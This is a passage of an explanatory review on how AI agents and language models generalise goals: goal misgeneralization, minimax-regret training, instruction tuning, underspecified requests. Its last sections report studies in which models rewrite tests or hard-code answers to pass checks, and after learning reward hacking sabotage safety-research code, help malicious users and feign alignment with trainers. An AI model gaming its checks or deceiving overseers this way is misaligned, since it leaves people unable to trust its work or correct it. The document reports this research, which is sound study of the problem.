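One agent was trained on 25-step games, in which some monsters almost always survived to the end, so always preferring shields to apples worked nearly as well as preferring them only while monsters remained. In 200-step games, this agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

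All the agents trained for at least 3 billion steps. That is 120 million games for the first agent and only 30 million for the 100-step agent, but the longer games included periods without monsters. Shah and colleagues point out that the short games also contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since no agent ever earned a point for picking up a shield. But training did little to correct an agent that overvalued shields, because it was already doing well.

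In another case, an agent ignored evidence it could see as it played. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and nobody told it the order. It gained points for each sphere it visited in the right order and lost points for a wrong one. Some training games included a partner that knew the order but might disappear partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

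Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent followed and kept losing points, doing far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could see its past rewards, so it could in principle have noticed the penalties and started to explore. But in training, following its partner had always been the right response. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn which ones to follow.

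Varying the starting conditions may not be enough when the agent's own progress creates the new situation. In a third game, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. A beginner chops so few trees that chopping faster always earns it more, so it can't learn the harm of chopping too many until it is skilled enough to do so. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the agent became good enough to clear nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Even with no trees left, a new one had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each step. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent destroyed the forest permanently.

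The same pattern appeared in an experiment without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums, each with exactly two unknown quantities to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent both with asking only about unknowns and with always asking a question.

We can easily name the missing situation in each of these cases afterwards, but listing every such situation beforehand is much harder. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables whenever its user wanted to see friends. Its designers could have varied the friends, restaurants and times without thinking to include a pandemic. Most of the games were also built to produce the failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens in ordinary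 training. The agent with the misleading partner is an exception, because its developers had built it for another purpose.

### Why rare cases barely affect ordinary training

Even if designers include the right cases in training, those cases may be too rare to affect what the agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem by separating levels that can expose a proxy goal (distinguishing levels) from levels that can't. A level can't expose the proxy if every best way of pursuing the proxy there is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, as in the kitchens with the bin by the back door. Moving the bin produces a distinguishing level.

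Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never finds exactly the best policy. If it accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, it accepts the proxy-pursuing agent whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if the bin is moved in one kitchen in a thousand, a robot that always goes to the back door loses at most 0.001 points on average.

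This proves only that ordinary training can settle on the proxy, but the way training works makes that more likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents learned from batches of 256 levels. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing, fewer than a quarter of the batches contain one. When a batch does, that level's effect competes with those of about 255 levels on which the proxy did perfectly well.

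The experiments used three maze games adapted from those of Langosco and colleagues. The share of distinguishing levels in the training sets ranged from 10 percent down to one in 100,000. For comparison, some sets had no distinguishing levels and others had only distinguishing levels.

| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
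| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2 percent was enough, so designers have no general threshold to aim for. Part of the difference depends on what the agent detects most easily. In the dish game, the researchers deliberately entered the dish's position into the agent's input six times and the cheese's once. When they entered each position once, very few distinguishing levels were usually enough for even ordinary training to teach the agent to go to the cheese.

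Longer training helped a little. When one level in a thousand distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, the dish agent gradually stopped pursuing the proxy after more than 200 million steps. When even fewer levels did, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were less effective than 200 million steps of most of the alternative methods.

### Training on the worst case

The alternative is to stop judging an agent by its average score. Regret is the difference between the best score anyone could get on a level and the score the agent gets. Suppose a perfectly emptied bin is worth 1 point. With the bin by the back door, the robot that always goes there has a regret of 0. With the bin under the sink, its regret is 1. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π with the smallest worst-case regret,

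min over π of max over levels θ of [*V**(θ) − *V*(π, θ)],

where *V*(π, θ) is the policy's expected score on level θ and *V**(θ) is the best possible one. In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the current agent has high regret and trains it on those. As long as the robot ignores where the bin is, the adversary keeps choosing kitchens in which the bin has moved.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing worst-case regret removes the problem of rarity under ideal conditions. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum falls short of the best possible score by at most ε on any level, and therefore by at most ε on average over any mixture of levels it meets later. Conversely, any policy that is within ε of the best under every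 possible mixture has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

The adversary needs to look for high regret, not just low scores. In some mazes, walls cut the cheese off completely, so every agent scores zero. An adversary that looked for low scores filled about 80 percent of its collection with such mazes in most versions of the corner game, and the agents learned almost nothing. An adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose these mazes, because no agent can score above zero in them and their regret is therefore zero.

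Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two kinds of adversary. One keeps a collection of levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The other also creates variations of levels, for example by moving a wall. In the corner game, every version of both methods led the agent to the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed 10 percent. When the editing adversary was given the best possible score for each level, it succeeded in all three games even if only one in 100,000 original levels was distinguishing.

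Designers seldom know the best possible score on a level, so the adversary usually has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest score the agent has ever had on that level. In the game with keys and chests, the editing adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did. When a level has only three chests, the agent rarely gets a high score by luck, so its best recorded score is low and close to its usual score. The adversary therefore passes over these levels, which are the ones the agent needs to train on.

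The adversary must also have access to distinguishing levels. If the original set contained none and the edits couldn't create any, the agents learned the proxy. When the edits could move the cheese or change the number of keys, the method worked even without distinguishing levels at the start. But someone had to make the cheese's position editable. Some agents also failed to find the cheese on particular squares.

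This depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If it is wrong there, searching for levels with high regret could make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose one flat in ten thousand has a sofa, and the robot earns slightly more by hiding rubbish behind it than by taking the rubbish out. A robot that takes the rubbish out has positive regret in that flat, because it scores less than it could. Once the robot has little regret anywhere else, the adversary will keep choosing the flat with the sofa until the robot learns to hide the rubbish. Under ordinary training, the robot might not have learned this, because it would rarely have encountered a sofa.

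### Goals from earlier training

Agents often train on tasks in sequence, so they start each new task with whatever they learned to pursue before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how earlier goals affect later ones. Their agents walked through small mazes to an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of them then trained on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents with different training histories.

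The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first in 100 attempts. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training. Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so it might have behaved erratically.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one over the other. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of those pairs, excluding near-ties.

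The agents usually followed shape more than colour, but not always. An agent trained to reach red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more than shape in one of their mazes. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. In both studies the training reward was fully consistent with pursuing either shape or colour, so what the agent later pursued depended on which features its network learned most easily.

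Agents often continued to value features of their first training goal after a second stage of training, even when the second goal had none of those features. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum is high enough for the agent to pursue the goal reliably. Suppose that sum is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. The agent first trains on red diamonds, so red and diamond each end up at 0.5. It then trains on red rings. Red is already at 0.5, so the remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and ring, which brings red to 0.75 and ring to 0.25.

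| Feature | After red diamonds | After red diamonds, then red rings | After red rings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After the second stage, the agent goes to red rings as reliably as an agent trained only on them, so the designer would see nothing wrong in its score. But given a green diamond and a green ring, it prefers the diamond, even though it has just finished training on rings.

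The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for the network partly confusing some features. With 57 adjustable numbers shared across 298 agents, it matched the direction of 87.7 percent of clear preferences. A version that included only the last stage of training matched 77.3 percent, and one that included both stages but ignored their order matched 87.1 percent. Overall, what an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than the order, although the order could make a large difference when two goals shared a feature.

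If these results hold more widely, designers can't assume that a later task will replace a bad goal from an earlier one. A household robot that has learned to go to the back door will learn little from a new chore that also takes place there, because going there already earns the reward. The new training has to include cases in which the old habit fails. In Brown and Young's model, training with a second, unrewarded object in the maze tends to lower the value of that object's features, so such cases can weaken an old goal as well as strengthen a new one.

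The evidence comes from one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training in simple mazes. Each agent trained only once, so chance may explain some of the individual preferences. Brown and Young didn't compare agents trained on two goals in sequence with agents trained on both together, so their work doesn't show whether mixing the tasks would have stopped the older goals from persisting.

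### Agents that are told the goal

Some agents trained on far more varied games have done well on games they had never played. The best-known are those DeepMind trained in 2021 in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generates both landscapes and games. They handled many unfamiliar games, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. This might seem to contradict the results with coins and cheese.

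But the XLand agents received a description of each game's goal as part of their input. Each goal combined simple conditions, such as being near a particular object, and the reward depended on whether those conditions held. Because the goals changed constantly, an agent that ignored the description would have scored badly. Training therefore included an enormous number of situations that distinguished agents that followed the description from agents that did not.

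DeepMind's later agent AdA, from 2023, had to work out more for itself because some of the rules about what happens when objects touch were hidden. It discovered them by experimenting over several attempts at the same task. It still received the goal as input, so it had to infer how the world worked but didn't have to infer what anyone wanted.

These are impressive results about following stated goals in new situations. They don't test whether an agent can infer an unstated goal, because the description contained everything the reward measured. To test that with the household robot, researchers would tell it only to empty the bin, then check whether it had learned from other chores to go round the vase. The agent with the misleading partner came closer to such a test because it had to discover the right order of the spheres for itself. It relied on its partner even when the rewards showed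 that the partner was wrong.

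## Does training language models on thousands of tasks teach them what users mean?

Like the XLand agents, a language model receives its goal as part of its input. But the goal comes in ordinary language, and people rarely write down everything they want. Suppose a user asks for an invitation to her father's retirement party in no more than 80 words. She doesn't say that the invitation should sound pleased for him, but almost anyone would assume so. She also forgets to give the date, which nobody could guess.

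To serve her well, a model has to follow the instruction she stated, infer the one she didn't, and notice that the date is missing so that it can ask for it or leave a gap. A model may be able to do one of these without the others, and most experiments have tested only whether models follow stated instructions.

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on many tasks, each stated as a written instruction with a good answer. The model has already learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and instruction tuning adjusts its weights to make the good answers more probable. It is the largest test so far of whether many tasks can teach an agent what people want, because the training sets contain hundreds or thousands of tasks and researchers can hold back whole kinds of task for testing. In basic instruction tuning, the model copies good answers and has no score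 to exploit. The main danger is that it learns a different rule that produces the same answers in training, as the CoinRun agent did.

### More tasks, better results on new ones

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and sorted them into 12 groups such as translation and reading comprehension. To test the model on translation as a new task, they trained it only on other groups. The model, FLAN, had 137 billion weights. With the best wording for each dataset, it outperformed GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets.

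They also varied the number of training groups from one to seven. Average performance on three held-out groups rose as they added groups, except for sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is favourable), and showed no sign of levelling off. Training with only the bare text or the dataset's name, instead of proper instructions, gave substantially worse results. Instruction tuning helped little with tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which the model could already do.

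In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) built a smaller model called T0, with 11 billion weights. When they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, the median score on each of the five held-out datasets rose both times. But adding datasets didn't reliably make the model less sensitive to how an instruction was worded. Training on several wordings of each task helped more, reducing the spread of scores on 7 of 11 datasets.

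The two groups got different results with small models. Instruction tuning made versions of FLAN with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. The T0 researchers found an improvement even at 3 billion weights. They suggest that their model's different initial training or their more varied wordings may explain the difference.

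Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected many more tasks for *Super-NaturalInstructions*, 1,616 in all, from 88 contributors. They trained models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by about the same amount, but extra examples of each task stopped helping after 64. A model with 770 million weights trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a model four times its size trained on 128 tasks (48.4). This fits the theoretical results on diversity, in which new kinds of task can teach a learner things that any number of repetitions cannot.

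The scores measure how much a model's answer overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0, compared with 74.3 for a model trained directly on the test tasks. So training on many tasks improves performance on new ones. But a high score doesn't show that the model used the instruction to reach its answer. Researchers also chose the tasks, which may differ a good deal from what ordinary users want.

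### What customers wanted

OpenAI trained InstructGPT mostly on requests that its customers had typed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that a team of about 40 contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly.

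Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, using about a million examples of each. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN version in 78 percent of comparisons and to those of the T0 version in 79 percent. Even the model from the first stage, which was trained only to imitate written answers, did better than both.

The public collections had plenty of tasks, but of the wrong kinds. Researchers favour classification and question answering because a program can score them. These made up only about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. InstructGPT also had an advantage because the test prompts came from the same service as its training prompts, though from different customers. On Wang and colleagues' test tasks, Tk-Instruct did better instead, scoring 62.0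 against 52.1 for InstructGPT, even though InstructGPT was 16 times as large. Each model did better on the kind of task it had trained on, which suggests that neither had learned a general way of working out what people want.

InstructGPT's training did reward it for meeting some unstated wishes. OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what each user had intended and to consider whether an answer was truthful or harmful, even if the user hadn't mentioned either. But the contractors had not written most of the requests, so the model learned from their guesses about what users meant. They agreed about which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time. Other contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model had learned more than the tastes of particular individuals.

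The contractors also passed on a shared bias toward humility. InstructGPT became evasive about simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model was evasive partly because OpenAI had told the contractors to reward humility.

More than 96 percent of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a computer program was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

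Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions. However, they picked the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They also note that it often answered in English. GPT-3 could already write French and answer questions about code if users phrased their requests carefully. Perhaps the model only had to generalise the habit of treating a request as something to carry out rather than as text to continue.

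### Did the models use the instructions?

A model can give the right answer without using the instruction. If nearly every pair of statements in its training data comes with the question of whether the second follows from the first, the model may learn to answer that question whenever it sees a pair of statements.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested this by varying the prompts. They gave models pairs of statements and scored them on whether they could tell if the second followed from the first. Proper prompts asked that question. Misleading prompts asked about something else, such as whether the text was about sport, and irrelevant prompts inserted an unrelated sentence, such as one about boiling bonito flakes. The models learned from between 4 and 256 examples with correct answers. They learned as fast with irrelevant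 prompts as with proper ones, and often did nearly as well with misleading ones, although each model did worse with at least one type of misleading prompt.

The examples may partly explain this. They showed that the right answer had nothing to do with sport, so a sensible learner might well have followed them and ignored the question. Webson and Pavlick also tested models without any examples. T0++, the version of T0 trained on the most datasets, was the only one that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other type of prompt. Even so, some misleading prompts did not lower its score. It scored 78 percent when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. All the text was grammatical, so if it had judged the grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored about 53 percent.

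The answer words mattered more than the instruction. With 32 examples, a small model called ALBERT was about 22 percentage points less accurate when it had to swap "yes" and "no" in its answers. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with yes-or-no answers than from a proper question with the answers "cat" or "dog". People can learn arbitrary answer words like these after a few tries.

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this on several hundred paid online workers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They chose statements for which the misleading question and the original task had opposite answers. For example, "a female rabbit is called a buck" shares many words with a sentence about male and female rabbits but doesn't follow from it. The answers to such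 items show whether someone followed the instruction or stuck to the familiar task.

When the inserted sentence was irrelevant, people also judged whether one statement followed from the other, so the models' doing so isn't evidence that they failed to understand. But when the prompt asked a different question, people answered it, while T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, tended to stick to the familiar task. GPT-3.5 did too, to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it always judged whether one followed from the other instead.

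### Learning what an answer looks like

If these models weren't getting much from the instructions, they may have improved after instruction tuning because they learned what an acceptable answer looks like. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this with the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks and a model with 770 million weights. They cut the definition of each classification task down to a list of allowed answers and removed the definitions of other tasks altogether. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models that had the full definitions. In a separate experiment, models trained with wrong worked examples did almost as well as models trained with correct ones, as long as training used no more than 50 examples per task.

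Kung and Peng then measured how often the models gave one of the allowed answers to a classification task, and compared the models with random guessing.

| Method | Allowed answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| One training example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random guess from the allowed answers | 100% | 42.6% |

Almost the entire gain from 12.8 to 43 percent could have come from learning which answers were allowed. If a model's allowed answers were no better than random guesses, each would have a 42.6 percent chance of being right. The model would then be right about 11.5 percent of the time when 27 percent of its answers were allowed, and about 41 percent of the time when 97 percent were. Both figures are close to the real scores.

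Guessing can't explain all the results, because accuracy rose to 52 percent with 200 training examples per task, and lucky guesses are much less likely on tasks without a list of allowed answers. In the test of shortened definitions, the prompts still contained two worked examples, so the models could have inferred the task from those. The experiment shows that definitions added little to the examples, not that models can't use definitions.

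Failing to follow the answer format can also hide a model's ability. T0 scored only 34 percent on the classification tasks, worse than guessing, because about a third of its answers were not among those allowed. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the allowed answers, it scored 51 percent.

How much of this applies to today's models is uncertain. None of these experiments included a model released after mid-2023, and Kung and Peng tested no model that had more than 7 billion weights or was trained on human ratings. They did find that Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights trained on the answers OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave to varied requests, was evidently using the definitions, since removing them lowered its score on open-ended tasks from 44.4 to 34.8. Together with the result for GPT-4, this suggests that learning the format is a good explanation for many early models and a poor one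 for later ones. These results don't show whether the improvement came from more varied training, larger models or human ratings.

### Constraints that were not in training

Tests of explicit constraints provide stronger evidence that recent models use what an instruction says. A widely used test, IFEval, has 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. By 2025, many leading models scored 80 percent or more, including some with only 2 billion weights. A model can't reach such scores just by producing typical answers, because the constraint appears only in the prompt.

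But it may have learned those 25 kinds of constraint individually. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 other kinds, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, all released in the first half of 2025, scored below 50 percent. The researchers conclude that most models had adapted too closely to the old test. But the new constraints were also designed to be hard, so part of the gap may come from their difficulty rather than their novelty. The scores are also more than a year old, so they don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

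Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether more varied training helps. They wrote 29 more kinds of constraint for training, none of which appears in IFBench, and combined them with those from IFEval. A program rewarded the model for each constraint it satisfied. The table shows the results for a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, constraints included in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
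| IFBench, new constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general quality of answers | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The model improved more on new constraints than on familiar ones, though it had much more room to improve on the new ones. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the test prompts had at most three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the lower limits. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

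The fall on AlpacaEval shows the drawback of rewarding only what a user has stated. If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, the constraint conflicts with writing a good recipe. Many ordinary models favour the recipe, but models with this training tended to favour the constraint. The checking program couldn't detect whether anyone could cook from the result. Asked for the party invitation, such a model would keep to 80 words but might write something nobody would want to send. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a second reward based on people's preferences.

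Later tests combine more constraints, and a few also cover the content of the answer. *LIFT* (2026) compares several of these tests. One, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts with up to 20 constraints each, but the constraints concern only the format, style or structure of the whole answer. LIFT-Bench adds requirements about what an answer must contain and constraints that apply to only part of it, which is closer to how people make requests. A model can still score perfectly on such a test without inferring anything the user left unsaid.

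### Requests with something missing

The large training collections tended to leave out examples that would teach a model to notice when a request lacks information. Reviewers for Super-NaturalInstructions checked that each instruction was clear and sufficient for an average speaker to do the task. OpenAI told its contractors to skip requests where the task was very unclear. These rules are sensible for producing good training data, but if every request in training is complete, a model that always answers immediately does as well as one that checks whether it has enough information. Adding a thousand more complete tasks wouldn't change that.

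Ouyang and colleagues noticed a similar problem when prompts contained false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain out of its altered state. They suspected this happened because few training prompts contained false assumptions, and expected that adding deliberately difficult cases would greatly reduce the problem.

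A missing detail is harder for a model to notice than an ambiguous word. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. If the daughter asks for a "formal" invitation, she may mean formal wording or a formal dress code. This is ambiguous, and a model can find both readings in the request itself. The request is also underspecified because it has no date, and nothing in its wording points to the omission. A model can write a fluent invitation with an invented date, and the user may not notice until the guests arrive on the wrong day. To avoid this, the model has to compare the request with what it knows about invitations, which it may have learned mainly from its original training on text, before it was trained to follow instructions.

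*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines research agents, which search for information and write long reports. It sorts their responses to incomplete questions into three types: the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption is often a good compromise when the assumption is easy to correct. For the invitation, the model could write "Saturday 14 June" and say that it made up the date. The third type covers two different failures, because an agent that noticed the gap but didn't mention it looks the same as one that never noticed.

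Researchers also have to separate noticing a gap in the instructions from filling it correctly. *AM-Bench* (2026) does this by giving agents several versions of the same task. One version is complete, and in the others the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. It scores the agent's work on every version against the same intended task, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing detail gets full credit without asking. It separately records whether the agent asked, and uses the agent's performance on the complete version to estimate how much an answer could have helped.

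An agent that asks questions more often doesn't necessarily gain more from them. The possible gain is roughly the share of attempts in which the agent asks, multiplied by how much better it would have done in those attempts with complete information. Suppose one agent asks in 60 percent of attempts, but mostly about details it would have guessed correctly. If complete information would raise its success rate in those attempts by only 5 percentage points, its possible gain across all attempts is 3 points. An agent that asks in only 20 percent of attempts could gain 10 points if complete information would add 50 points in those attempts.

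Asking questions also has drawbacks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies software tasks in which an agent can question a simulated user before starting work. Unnecessary questions waste the user's time, and the answers can fill the agent's context with irrelevant material. A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. For example, a customer who reports a broken web page can describe what she clicked on, but probably doesn't know which part of the program produced the error. The study describes agents as still prone to failure when requests are incomplete, but it relies partly on research from 2024 and 2025 and may underestimate how well the newest agents handle such requests.

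Simulated users can supply the incomplete requests that the older collections lacked. To learn when to ask, a model needs complete requests, requests with gaps it should ask about, and requests with gaps it can safely fill itself. If every training request had something missing, the model could learn to ask every time, as Gopher did when its examples all contained unknown quantities.

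## Do habits learned on some tasks, good or bad, spread to others?

A model that follows unfamiliar instructions well may still cheat when it gets the chance. Researchers can find out what a model has learned in general by rewarding a habit on one set of tasks and then looking for it on tasks that are as different as possible.

Suppose the household robot has earned points by hiding rubbish behind the sofa, and its owner now asks it to put away the laundry. If it has learned only to hide rubbish behind the sofa, it will put the laundry away properly. If it has learned to hide things wherever the camera can't see, it will push the clothes under the bed. Or it may have learned that its owner's wishes don't matter, in which case it might mislead her even in chores that involve no camera. Any of these lessons would have earned it the same points for hiding rubbish.

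### From a number puzzle to other programs

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number puzzle in which the researchers could count every hack. The model must combine a few given numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each one once, to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so instead of solving the puzzle, it can change the target to something easier or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. Passing the test earns the reward. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately and did not use the result in training.

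Khalifa and colleagues began by training eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took models that hadn't hacked and first trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model that had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, so the examples included some hacks, fewer than 200 in all (about 1.2 percent).

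After the same reinforcement learning as before, most of the models with 7 or 8 billion weights hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked most often, in 96 percent of attempts in the final test. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training, this model almost never hacked and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. The reward had the same flaw both times, but only the first set of examples showed the model how to exploit it. This fits Turner's argument that training strengthens only what helped to produce an agent's actions.

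The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights never took up hacking despite the examples. Some smaller models hacked only a little at first, but they hacked far more when the researchers raised the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples to between 5 and 20 percent.

To see whether the habit spread, Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The models could see up to three of each problem's tests, with the rest hidden. Another language model looked for solutions that copied expected answers from the visible tests instead of solving the problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of such hacks rose from 3 percent before this training to 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4 to 41 percent in a version specialised for programming. A third model, Qwen3-8B, was still at 3 percent after imitating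 the examples but reached 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had hacked the number puzzle by rewriting the test, whereas on HumanEval the models wrote the expected answers into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward. A control experiment partly supports this. When the researchers reduced the reward for hacks in the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to as little as 15 percent. This was still well above the original 3 percent, so something else in the training probably contributed.

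### From cheating to other misconduct

HumanEval and the number puzzle both involve programs and tests, so a model could carry over a habit of making tests pass without treating people any differently. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies a much wider spread called emergent misalignment, which Betley and other researchers discovered in 2025. After learning from examples to write insecure code without warning the user, a model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

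Cheating on harmless tasks can have a similar effect. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), is a collection of tasks that reveal how the answer will be scored. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, by Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), gives the example of a thank-you note that scores well if it contains many phrases such as "grateful". Taylor and colleagues found that models trained on such cheating also misbehaved in other ways. Most of their training examples were deliberate hacks, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

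MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied the question in conditions closer to the way companies train their products. They used reinforcement learning to train versions of Anthropic's model Claude on programming tasks that the models could hack. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the models that learned to hack later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims.

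Other models have learned to hack without changing so drastically. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights, on hackable programming tasks. Its hack rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a hack could pass. But none of the models in the study gave extreme answers more than 0.5 percent of the time on questions designed to detect emergent misalignment. Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), who built the training tasks, had also reported that models that learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning alone did not become extremely misaligned.

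A bad habit can also spread without showing up in the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make "a quick buck", but it did 4.3 percent of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, but never to the same remark about a road trip.

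This matters for the idea that enough good tasks will outweigh a few bad ones. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. The last column shows the results when the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, which is text written as it would be in a program.

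| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Ordinary questions | Answer requested as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

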